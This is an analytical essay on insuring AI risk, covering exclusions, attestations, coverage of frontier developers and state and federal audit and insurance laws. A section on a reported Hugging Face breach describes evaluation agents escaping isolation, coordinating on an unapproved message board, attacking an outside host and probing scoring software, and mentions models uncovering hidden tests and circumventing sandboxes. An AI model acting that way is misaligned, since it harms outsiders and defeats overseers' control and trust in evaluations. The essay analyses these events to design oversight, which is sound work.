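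Exclusions could also lead companies to buy AI cover separately, which would give insurers a chance to set conditions. Cyber insurance developed this way after insurers removed cyber losses from general policies. But businesses could already buy separate cyber cover when the Insurance Services Office addressed cyber risk in its standard forms. Trades Coverage found no state-licensed insurer offering contractors a separate policy to replace the AI cover they are losing.

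In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses, more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for generative AI cover. The Association advises caution about this surprisingly high figure. Even if it is accurate, a company would already have to spend $800,000 a year on insurance for a 10 per cent increase to equal the cost of an $80,000 audit, and that would leave nothing to pay claims. Smaller companies are more likely to face a questionnaire than an audit.

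Insuraviews' analysts expect insurers to split into those that exclude AI completely and those that restore cover for AI use that a company discloses and an auditor can check. An exclusion with that kind of exception could work as a premium-linked attestation. The refund company's policy, for example, might exclude all generative AI except agents listed in the policy, each with an outside test report less than three months old and a failure rate below 0.5 per cent. The company would then lose its AI cover if a test were late, which is a much stronger incentive than losing a $50,000 discount. It would also have to keep good records, because American courts generally expect a policyholder to prove that an exception to an exclusion applies.

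### Insurers that ask about AI governance

An article on the OECD's AI policy website, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, argues that insurers should make full cover depend on good AI risk management instead of excluding AI. They could require documented models, checks for bias, adversarial testing and a plan for responding to incidents. They could take these requirements from existing frameworks, such as NIST's, and charge less to companies that do more. (The article gives its authors' views, not the OECD's.)

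The article uses cyber insurance as its model and says insurers' questionnaires improved security across whole industries. Schwarcz and Wolff's account of those questionnaires is much less encouraging. The article also notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complex mortgage securities they could not properly assess. That example partly supports the insurers that now exclude AI, because refusing to guarantee those securities would have spared insurers heavy losses. Requiring risk management is safer than excluding AI only if the insurer can tell good risk management from bad.

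A few insurers have started to ask applicants about their AI. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters now require applicants to answer structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, and Jia and colleagues mention insurers that examine a company's AI systems and governance before agreeing to insure it. CSIS doesn't list Beazley's questions or say which answers would lead Beazley to refuse an applicant. If Beazley asks only whether a company has an AI policy and someone in charge of it, its underwriters will learn as little as cyber insurers did from yes-or-no questions.

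## Insuring the companies that build frontier models

The maker of the refund agent can cap refunds and check the agent's answers, but it rents the underlying model and can't examine it closely. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable general-purpose models, can examine their own models closely. They also hold most of the test results on the most serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An insurer can demand those results only if the developer wants to buy insurance from it.

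### What is known of their cover

*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says the largest AI companies have the usual business policies, such as general liability and cyber. Trout thinks these policies probably cover most small AI accidents, at least until insurers exclude AI from them. But he is almost certain that they exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one event. If a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit per claim is $5 million, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50.

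According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has no more than about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own balance sheet. But Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, says insurance "didn't fully pay for" the settlement, which suggests that insurers paid some of it. CSIS adds that Anthropic has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements.

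Anthropic discusses its insurance risks in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the American public. It warns that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", would have the capacity or expertise to cover it. It also says that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. The National Law Review quotes the main passages.

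Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so companies tend to list everything. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing concerns risks, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. The warning therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic asked for a huge policy and was turned down.

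However, people who sell insurance describe a similar shortage. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re's $50 million limit for model errors is about 3 per cent of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Nick Studer, who heads the insurance brokerage at Marsh, also says too little cover is available, but that this is changing.

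### A discount worth half an hour of revenue

Suppose OpenAI has a $300 million policy and pays an assumed 5 per cent of the limit, or $15 million a year. The insurer offers an assumed 25 per cent discount, worth $3.75 million, if OpenAI attests to its evaluations and lets an outsider check them. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, which OpenAI has not confirmed. If that figure is right, the discount equals about 0.005 per cent of annual revenue, or about 28 minutes of revenue.

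The discount would still pay for an audit at either of Brundage and colleagues' first two levels, by their rough cost estimates. The refund company, by contrast, would lose money on its audit. A developer has no financial reason to refuse the discount if it only has to test and report.

Acting on a bad result costs far more. If a new model would bring in an extra $7 billion a year, each day of delay costs about $19 million in revenue, and the discount would cover less than five hours of delay. An insurer that wants a developer to hold back a model until it passes a test needs some influence other than the discount.

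### Investors, directors and customers

Investors could give AI developers some reason to buy insurance. According to the Hindustan Times report, insurers sell specialty policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure investors and regulators. Even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk, often using simulated tests, and risked its own money on that assessment. A developer might therefore buy $50 million of cover even if it could easily pay a claim of that size itself.

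But investors seem willing to buy without that reassurance. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that investors ordered far more shares than Anthropic offered, even though the company had warned that its insurance might be inadequate. New shareholders won't be able to force a change by voting, because a company that the founders control will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic will generally choose most of the board.

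Directors' and officers' cover may matter more, because it protects the people who decide whether to release a model. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses rising costs for this cover. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested using this cover to enforce a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls. He said that if staff report a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors.

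A director who could lose a house over a lawsuit will care more about this than OpenAI cares about $3.75 million. Sacks's idea could also discourage staff from writing reports, since nobody can lose their cover over a report that was never written. An insurer could reduce that risk by refusing to pay only when directors received a report and did nothing. But this would depart from industry practice, since Baker and Griffith found that insurers selling this cover rarely asked for specific precautions.

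Large customers have the most money to withhold. Trout says that a developer can hardly do business with large companies without general liability and cyber policies. Meeting that requirement currently shows only that the developer has a policy. A bank could also require cover for what an AI agent does, backed by an outside test report. If customers who provide 1 per cent of OpenAI's supposed $70 billion in annual revenue insisted on this, $700 million a year would be at stake, nearly 190 times the discount.

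According to Sellers, Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses for some customers without limit. A customer that can get such a promise could probably get a test report too. Smaller customers have less bargaining power, and CSIS says that developers' contracts usually cap what the developers owe and leave businesses to bear the remaining losses.

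### Trout's framework

Trout uses two steps to judge whether insurance will make an industry safer. He first looks for reasons companies take too little care when they face only the courts and the market. These reasons determine how much insurers could improve safety. He then asks whether insurers are likely to achieve that improvement, which depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market.

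A company may take too little care because it couldn't pay for the harm it might do, because it expects a government rescue, or because caution would put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its managers may also misjudge the danger. Trout cites research showing that people either ignore very small probabilities or greatly exaggerate them, and that people manage rare risks worse in young industries that haven't yet had a disaster. Managers who expect to leave in a few years have little reason to spend this year's profit on preventing an accident that may be decades away. By charging a premium, an insurer can make the company bear some of that future cost now.

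Trout then applies the framework to frontier developers. He finds the most room for improvement in catastrophes that hurt outsiders, for four main reasons:

- **Safety research.** It costs a lot at the start, and competitors can use the results, so each developer does too little.
- **The race for customers.** A developer that pauses to test may lose its market to one that doesn't.
- **Shared reputation.** An accident on the scale of Three Mile Island at one developer could damage them all, but a careless company bears only part of that cost.
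- **Overconfidence.** Founders of young companies with venture capital behind them tend to be optimists.

Anthropic's filing supports the second of these. In it, the company warns that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). CBS News reports that Anthropic also warns that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

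Developers may also hope for a government rescue, since the Wall Street Journal reports that some industry officials want the government to backstop AI liability. A developer that expects taxpayers to pay for the worst accidents has less reason to prevent them.

### Could a developer pay for a disaster?

Writers on AI insurance often begin with the problem of judgment-proof companies, which can't pay the damages they owe. Trout asks whether each developer could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks insurers would cover for one company. He thought in 2025 that a liability of that size could bankrupt several AI start-ups, though Anthropic might be able to raise the money. He was unsure about OpenAI. He saw little problem at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

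Anthropic has grown since Trout put its annual revenue at about $2 billion and its value at about $60 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* relays estimates that it could be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. It had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to the passage thezvi quotes. A $20 billion judgment would take about 15 per cent of the cash and investments combined.

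AI developers' reported losses are a poor guide to whether they can pay victims. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of this came from accounting charges, mostly because its convertible notes rose in value along with the company. By thezvi's calculation, its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. OpenAI reportedly lost $60.4 billion in 2025, including an operating loss of $20.9 billion, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Neither figure shows how much cash OpenAI could pay victims.

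A company can also run out of cash when victims need it. Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, under contracts it mostly can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. If a disaster drove away its customers, Anthropic would still owe that money, and the cloud companies would compete with victims for whatever was left. Its share price would probably fall too, making it harder to raise more money.

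Even so, insurance would do little about this problem at Anthropic. Insurers might pay for a $20 billion disaster, but Anthropic could pay for that itself. In a $500 billion disaster, $20 billion of insurance would leave most victims unpaid. Trout agrees about the largest developers, and thinks insurers would help more with smaller ones. His case for insuring the largest developers therefore depends on racing, overconfidence and the other reasons.

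### Why a racing company would avoid a strict insurer

Trout's argument is weakest where it moves from what insurers could do to what they would do. He gives three reasons to expect insurers to handle rare disasters better than their customers. First, insurers work with statistics instead of intuition. Second, the insurers that have survived have learned to charge more when they are unsure. Third, regulators make insurers prepare for very bad years. European rules, for example, require an insurer to hold enough capital to have at least a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving a year's foreseeable losses.

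Statistics are of limited use because there is no record of AI catastrophes. The capital rules could give an insurer less reason to study such catastrophes, because the easiest way to survive one is to sell very little cover for it. An insurer with a $50 million policy loses $50 million whether the developer causes $100 million of damage or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between the two. The low coverage limits sold today suggest that insurers are doing this.

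Developers may not want strict insurers either, because the faults an insurer could correct also make a developer less likely to buy insurance. A company in a race has a reason to reject any policy that could delay its next model, especially if its rivals can go without one. Overconfidence has the same effect, and Trout himself cites research in which overconfident people tend not to buy insurance.

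A developer can buy insurance without an outsider judging its risks if it sets up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Captives can be useful for managing money, but the owner bears a captive's losses, so the captive has little reason to be stricter than its owner.

Trout accepts that the market won't fix this by itself. He wants a law that requires developers to carry catastrophe cover, preferably from a specialised insurer that they own together. His employer, AIUC, might gain from such a law. The insurer could share safety research among its members, and no member could leave it for a more lenient insurer.

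A discount would also have more effect on policies of that size. At the assumed rate of 5 per cent, $20 billion of cover would cost $1 billion a year, and a 25 per cent discount would save $250 million. That would pay for 13 days of delay in the earlier example, instead of less than five hours. Thirteen days is long enough to repeat a set of tests, though probably not to repair a serious fault in a model.

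### One faulty model and a thousand claims

Insurers already carry some of the risk of developers' mistakes because they insure the developers' customers. Many of these businesses rely on the same few models, so their insurers face accumulation risk, the risk that a single event leads to many claims at once.

An invented example shows why this makes insurance so expensive. An insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It expects ten losses a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will have 19 or fewer in all but about one year in 200, so it needs at most $19 million to meet the European standard.

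Now suppose all 1,000 use one model, and their losses come only from a fault that has a 1 per cent chance of appearing each year. The insurer's average loss is still $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It must have that $1 billion available every year, because the standard covers events even rarer than one year in 100.

The average loss is $10,000 per business whether or not the businesses share a model, but premiums also have to cover the return that investors want on the insurer's capital. If they want 8 per cent, the insurer of independent businesses has to charge each about $10,700, and the insurer of businesses that share a model has to charge each about $89,200.

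| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in a very bad year | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Premium for each business | about $10,700 | about $89,200 |

Real losses would fall between these extremes, because some businesses would catch the fault before it did damage. CSIS compares the risk with terrorism and pandemics, for which private insurers have also struggled to provide enough cover.

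The developer is in the best position to find a fault in its model before the fault reaches all 1,000 businesses that use it, so its tests are more useful to those businesses' insurers than any single customer's tests, even if the insurers don't cover the developer itself. An insurer could ask each applicant which model it uses, then charge less if the model's developer publishes independent test results. Customers would start to ask developers for those results to lower their own premiums. The revenue at stake for a developer could then be much larger than a discount on its own policy.

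Some policies have begun to record the information this would require. Bloomberg Law describes AI policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems, which the policyholder can't explain. That exclusion could remove most of the cover for a business that uses a large language model. Anthropic itself says that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

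Most exclusions apply equally to every model, so they give developers no such reason to publish their tests. Marsh has told insurers that excluding AI would be a step backward, and it plans to advise clients to look for another insurer if one insists on an exclusion.

### The breach of Hugging Face

While OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

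METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring software worked, rather than steal the answers.

An insurer would not have learned about this from an attestation containing only test results. Demanding more evaluations could even increase the danger, because each cyber evaluation gives a capable agent another chance to escape. The insurer also needs statements about how the developer runs its tests.

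It had reason to ask for them before July. METR reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered hidden tests and source code during an evaluation. In a filing published after the breach, Anthropic said that its models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". A sandbox is a closed environment for running software safely.

An insurer could have required three statements from OpenAI, with a check for each.

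| Statement before the test | What happened in July | How an insurer could check |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can't reach any system outside the test | They broke into Hugging Face | Inspect the network rules; pay specialists to look for a way out |
| The agents can communicate only through channels that staff record | They used an unapproved board | Leave a harmless message with one agent and see whether it reaches another |
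| Staff will detect and stop an attack on an outsider within an hour | OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended | Stage an attack on a decoy and time the response |

The first check is the least reliable. A few specialists might spend a week looking for a way out of the network and miss one that hundreds of agents find. They would also inspect only one configuration, which engineers may change for the next evaluation. The insurer could ask for a new inspection before each high-risk test, but a developer that tests constantly might not accept the delay.

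Timing the response to a staged attack is more useful, because the insurer doesn't have to know how the agents might escape. If staff take two days to notice the staged attack, the insurer learns that the third statement is false before anyone is harmed. An alarm for staff on every unexpected outside connection would help in the same way, and the insurer could later inspect the alarm's records.

These checks would be affordable, unlike inspections of a cyber insurer's small customers. Inspections costing $300,000 would use only 2 per cent of a $15 million annual premium. But OpenAI would still have to let the insurer into some of its most sensitive systems, and a 25 per cent discount might not be enough to persuade it.

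The usual penalty for a false statement, voiding the policy, would also be weak. If OpenAI had honestly but wrongly stated that its agents were isolated, an insurer in New York might have been able to void its policy. But losing $300 million of cover would cost OpenAI at most that amount, which is about a day and a half of revenue at the reported rate. An insurer would probably have more effect if it could stop the next test until OpenAI had repaired the isolation, though OpenAI would have to grant it that power in the policy.

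## Laws that would license auditors or require insurance

An insurer could stop OpenAI's next test only if OpenAI had agreed to that in its insurance policy, but a government can fine a developer or suspend its model without the developer's consent. Few governments have used this power to set rules for how developers test their models. Some lawmakers want to license private bodies to judge developers' safeguards, while some scholars would instead require developers to buy insurance.

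### What the law requires so far

The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. If a developer's own information isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $70 billion in revenue could be fined up to $2.1 billion.

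The Act does not specify the protocols, however. A voluntary code of practice adds some detail, but developers still largely choose which tests they run.

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose very similar duties, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, and must send the state its risk assessments and reports of serious safety incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but Illinois will require one every year from 2028.

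The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this rule to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions to protect secrets.

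The audit checks compliance, but the developer still chooses its own evaluation methods. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to give each new model 50 hacking tasks and to treat any score below 60 per cent as safe. The auditor can check that the developer ran the 50 tasks and acted on the score. The Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether 50 tasks are enough, or whether a model that scores 59 per cent is safe.

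An insurer could ask both questions. It could also demand the unredacted audit report as a condition of cover, since the developer has to keep a copy. Its standards might gain some legal force, because the framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If insurers and developers agreed on a test for whether agents can escape from a closed environment, each developer would have to explain its approach to that test. Once a developer promised to use the test, the auditor would check whether it had. But a developer could instead explain that it had chosen a different test.

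The penalties in Illinois are light. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is less than eight minutes of sales at OpenAI's reported revenue, and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord.

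None of these American rules specifies which tests a frontier developer must run or what score is good enough. The state laws don't apply to the maker of the refund agent, because it rents its model instead of training one. Apart from its customers, its insurer may be the only outsider with a reason to ask for test results.

### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that a government licenses to assess AI developers or their products. Weil credits Gillian Hadfield with the idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, and the nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation. Supporters think that legislators understand AI less well than developers, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They argue that verifiers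 are closer to the technology, and that competition should push them to keep their methods current.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that six members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced in July, would apply this idea to the largest developers. A developer that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over a three-year period would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would judge whether its safeguards are adequate and could therefore object that 50 hacking tasks are too few.

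An applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods and a way to keep them up to date. An official in the Department of Commerce would decide whether they were good enough. A licensed verifier would report at least every six months.

If a verifier finds, for example, that a developer's agents can escape from their test environment, it sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the planned response is enough. If the verifier believes the fault poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. In less urgent cases, the bill's section on verification penalises a developer that fails to respond, but it doesn't appear to penalise one that responds by rejecting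 the verifier's advice.

A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had pointed out the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to issue long lists of warnings, even though they would also have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. A developer may find it hard to tell which of the warnings are serious.

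The bill would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic losses from models they assessed, except for death or serious physical injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some immunity may be necessary to attract applicants, since a firm that earns a few million dollars a year could not survive a claim for billions. But the bill's immunity would stop an insurer that had paid for a catastrophe from recovering money from a careless verifier. CoWorx's insurer is trying to make this kind of recovery from the technology suppliers it blames for a ransomware attack.

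The sponsors want one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 says the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. That could include Illinois's audit requirement. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as still pending there.

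### Connecticut's pilot and California's SB 813

Connecticut has enacted a pilot programme. Weil reports that the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five verifiers, and that their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability.

The governor signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the Senate approved the Assembly's amendments 37 to 0 on 30 August, according to the official history in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also lists the bill as passed. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Weil wrote on 29 July 2026 that the bill had failed, but the official history shows that it was still pending then.

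The final law, however, omits the protection from lawsuits that Weil criticised. Under an early version, as CalMatters summarises it, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but the final law omits that too. Fathom sponsored the later version and several technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

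The remaining scheme is voluntary, so no company has to hire a verifier. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose verifiers and remove bad ones. Verifiers may take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. On the same day, the governor signed a second bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

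A clause in SB 813 could affect premiums. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The refund company's safeguards cut its premium from $200,000 to $150,000, but that saving didn't cover an $80,000 audit. If the audit also helped in court and reduced the claims the insurer had to pay by a further fifth, the premium would fall to $120,000 and the total saving would just cover the audit. But $30,000 of that saving would come from winning lawsuits rather than from preventing bad refunds.

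### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

Weil objects that under most of these schemes the developer chooses and pays its own verifier, the same conflict of interest that discredited credit-rating agencies after the 2008 crisis. A government office could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but it would need the technical expertise that governments lacked in the first place.

He would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would have a reason to estimate the risk accurately, because they would lose money on claims if they underestimated it and lose customers if they overestimated it. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess the models themselves or hire evaluators, and would base premiums on what they could observe before any loss, such as training compute, evaluation results and how widely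 the developer had released the model.

Each policy would cover a developer's whole operation for a year, to keep up with the pace of change. Ordinary model updates would fall under the existing policy. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer started a new frontier training run, released a model for anyone to download, or found capabilities beyond those that evaluators had tested.

Solvency rules depend on estimates of how likely the worst losses are, so Weil seems too optimistic in arguing that officials could supervise this system without judging which models are safe. The European standard requires an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving the year. Suppose an insurer's only large risk is a $20 billion AI disaster. If the disaster has a 0.4 per cent annual chance of happening, it falls outside the standard and the insurer needs no capital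 for it. If the chance is 0.6 per cent, the insurer needs the whole $20 billion. Nobody can measure such a chance precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

The regulator could avoid the problem by requiring the insurer to hold the full $20 billion in any case. Paying investors an 8 per cent return on that capital would add $1.6 billion a year to the premium.

### Trout's narrower requirement

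Trout also supports compulsory insurance, but only for catastrophic risks and with high limits. He rejects a broad law requiring many AI companies to carry small amounts of cover. Such a law would partly duplicate what large customers already demand from their suppliers. It would also do little about disasters, because an insurer that could lose only $1 million has little reason to study them, whereas one with $20 billion at stake could justify spending tens of millions of dollars a year studying its customer.

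A broad law would better protect the shops that use the refund agent. If the agent's maker couldn't pay a $1.1 million judgment, even a small compulsory policy would let the shop recover most of its money. So the choice between the two laws depends on which victims a legislature most wants to protect.

Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive that covers only its owner. Suppose a developer put $1 billion into a captive, which then issued it a $20 billion policy. The captive could pay only the first $1 billion of losses from a disaster. A mutual insurer owned by several developers would have stronger reasons to check its members. If six developers shared the losses equally, a $20 billion disaster at one of them would cost each about $3.3 billion.

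Trout is more confident than Weil that insurers can deal with rare disasters. Weil expects the most extreme risks to have little effect on premiums, because an insurer could not pay for such a disaster. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

| Law or proposal | Who judges the risk | What the judge can lose after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
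| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor, but only for compliance | Reputation and future clients |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier | Its licence |
| California's SB 813 | A verifier, if the company wants one | Its state designation |
| Weil's proposal | An insurer | Claims up to the limit that the law requires |
| Trout's proposal | An outside insurer or a mutual | Claims up to a high limit for catastrophes |

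Weil says Congress could connect verification to insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act, but it would also have to rewrite the immunity clause. Under the current clause, an insurer licensed as a verifier might argue that it did not have to pay catastrophe claims under its own policy.

### Incident data and a federal backstop

CSIS proposes that the government help insurers with incident data and a federal backstop, a promise to pay part of the losses too large for private insurers.

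The new laws will give insurers less data than they might hope. Illinois law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are not known to have injured anyone, so the breach might not have qualified, though it might have under another heading if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement.

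Insurers won't see the individual Illinois reports either, since the reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2029 the state will publish anonymous, combined information once a year. To judge whether a safeguard works, an insurer needs to know which safeguards failed in each incident and how much the failure cost. The state could share those details with insurers under a confidentiality agreement. Otherwise, an insurer would have to ask each applicant for copies of its own reports.

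Weil points to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, as a model for a government backstop. Under the terms renewed in 2019, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its annual premiums in the covered lines of insurance. The government pays 80 per cent of the losses above that and the insurer pays the rest, up to an annual total of $100 billion across the programme. Weil notes that Congress could choose a different cap for AI.

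Suppose an AI insurer with $1 billion in annual premiums faced a $20 billion loss under the same terms. It would pay a $200 million deductible and a fifth of the remaining $19.8 billion, or about $4.2 billion in total. The government would pay the other $15.8 billion. The insurer could sell the policy with far less capital, but above the deductible it would save only 20 cents for each dollar of harm that its inspections prevented.

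The terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance, although the government can recover some of what it pays out later. For AI, Congress could charge for the backstop, and charge less for developers that do well in independent tests. The government would then be using a premium-linked attestation itself.

### Prices without a loss history

Critics doubt that anyone can price an AI catastrophe. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses, and that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell cover. If an insurer thinks the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss is between one in 1,000 and one in 50, its expected yearly cost is between $20 million and $400 million. A cautious insurer would base its premium on the higher figure. If a developer could persuade the insurer that the chance was no more than one in 200, that cost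 would fall to $100 million. Weil thinks this would work like a tax on opacity, which developers could reduce by making their systems easier to evaluate.

Clean tests alone could not prove such a low chance, so the insurer would have to judge how well the developer contains and monitors its models. Even competent insurers could set very different prices. The developer would probably choose the cheapest insurer, which might be the one that least understood the danger. Even if the true chance were one in 50 a year, that insurer would have an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without a loss. Weil is right that underpricing eventually costs insurers money, but they could learn this too late to improve safety.

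### Losses beyond any insurer's capital

Weil puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at an estimated $16 trillion. A $20 billion policy would cover about 0.125 per cent of that. For larger harms, he suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as nuclear operators do.

He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses. Suppose a developer's agents escape and do $5 million of damage, and a court finds that the same carelessness had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. Punitive damages of $500 million would make the developer pay for the risk it took. But the court would have to estimate that probability, which is as hard for a judge as for an underwriter. The award would also be 100 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the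 compensation will be constitutional, although it has let courts consider the harm a defendant might have caused.

Weil's final reply is that largely the same precautions reduce both insurable losses and the risk of catastrophe. His example is the Hugging Face breach, in which containment failed. The argument is convincing for containment, but an insurer will concentrate on whatever produces the most claims. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was over copyright, and requiring a developer to check the sources of its training data would not stop its model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

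### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Reasonable people could disagree about whether faster drug research is worth a small chance of an attack that kills thousands. That is a political question, and the bill would leave much of the answer to private verifiers. The Department of Commerce would have to invite public comment on its regulations, but the bill doesn't provide for comment on licence applications, which would include the verifiers' benchmarks.

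The public would have even less say over an insurer's standard, because an insurance policy is a private contract. The standard would also probably not account for injuries that nobody can sue over.

Legislatures can keep some control over private standards. California's law requires verifiers to report their methods to the legislature every year. Its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Lawmakers could also decide whether to make an insurers' test binding, as they do with the National Electrical Code.

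Insurers might lobby to weaken liability law. They pay less when accidents are rarer and when victims find it harder to sue, and American insurers have campaigned for both. In 1983 State Farm, a large car insurer, persuaded the Supreme Court that the government had not justified scrapping a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. Insurers have also long lobbied for limits on damages. A legislature could reduce this danger by settling who is liable for AI harm before it makes insurance compulsory.

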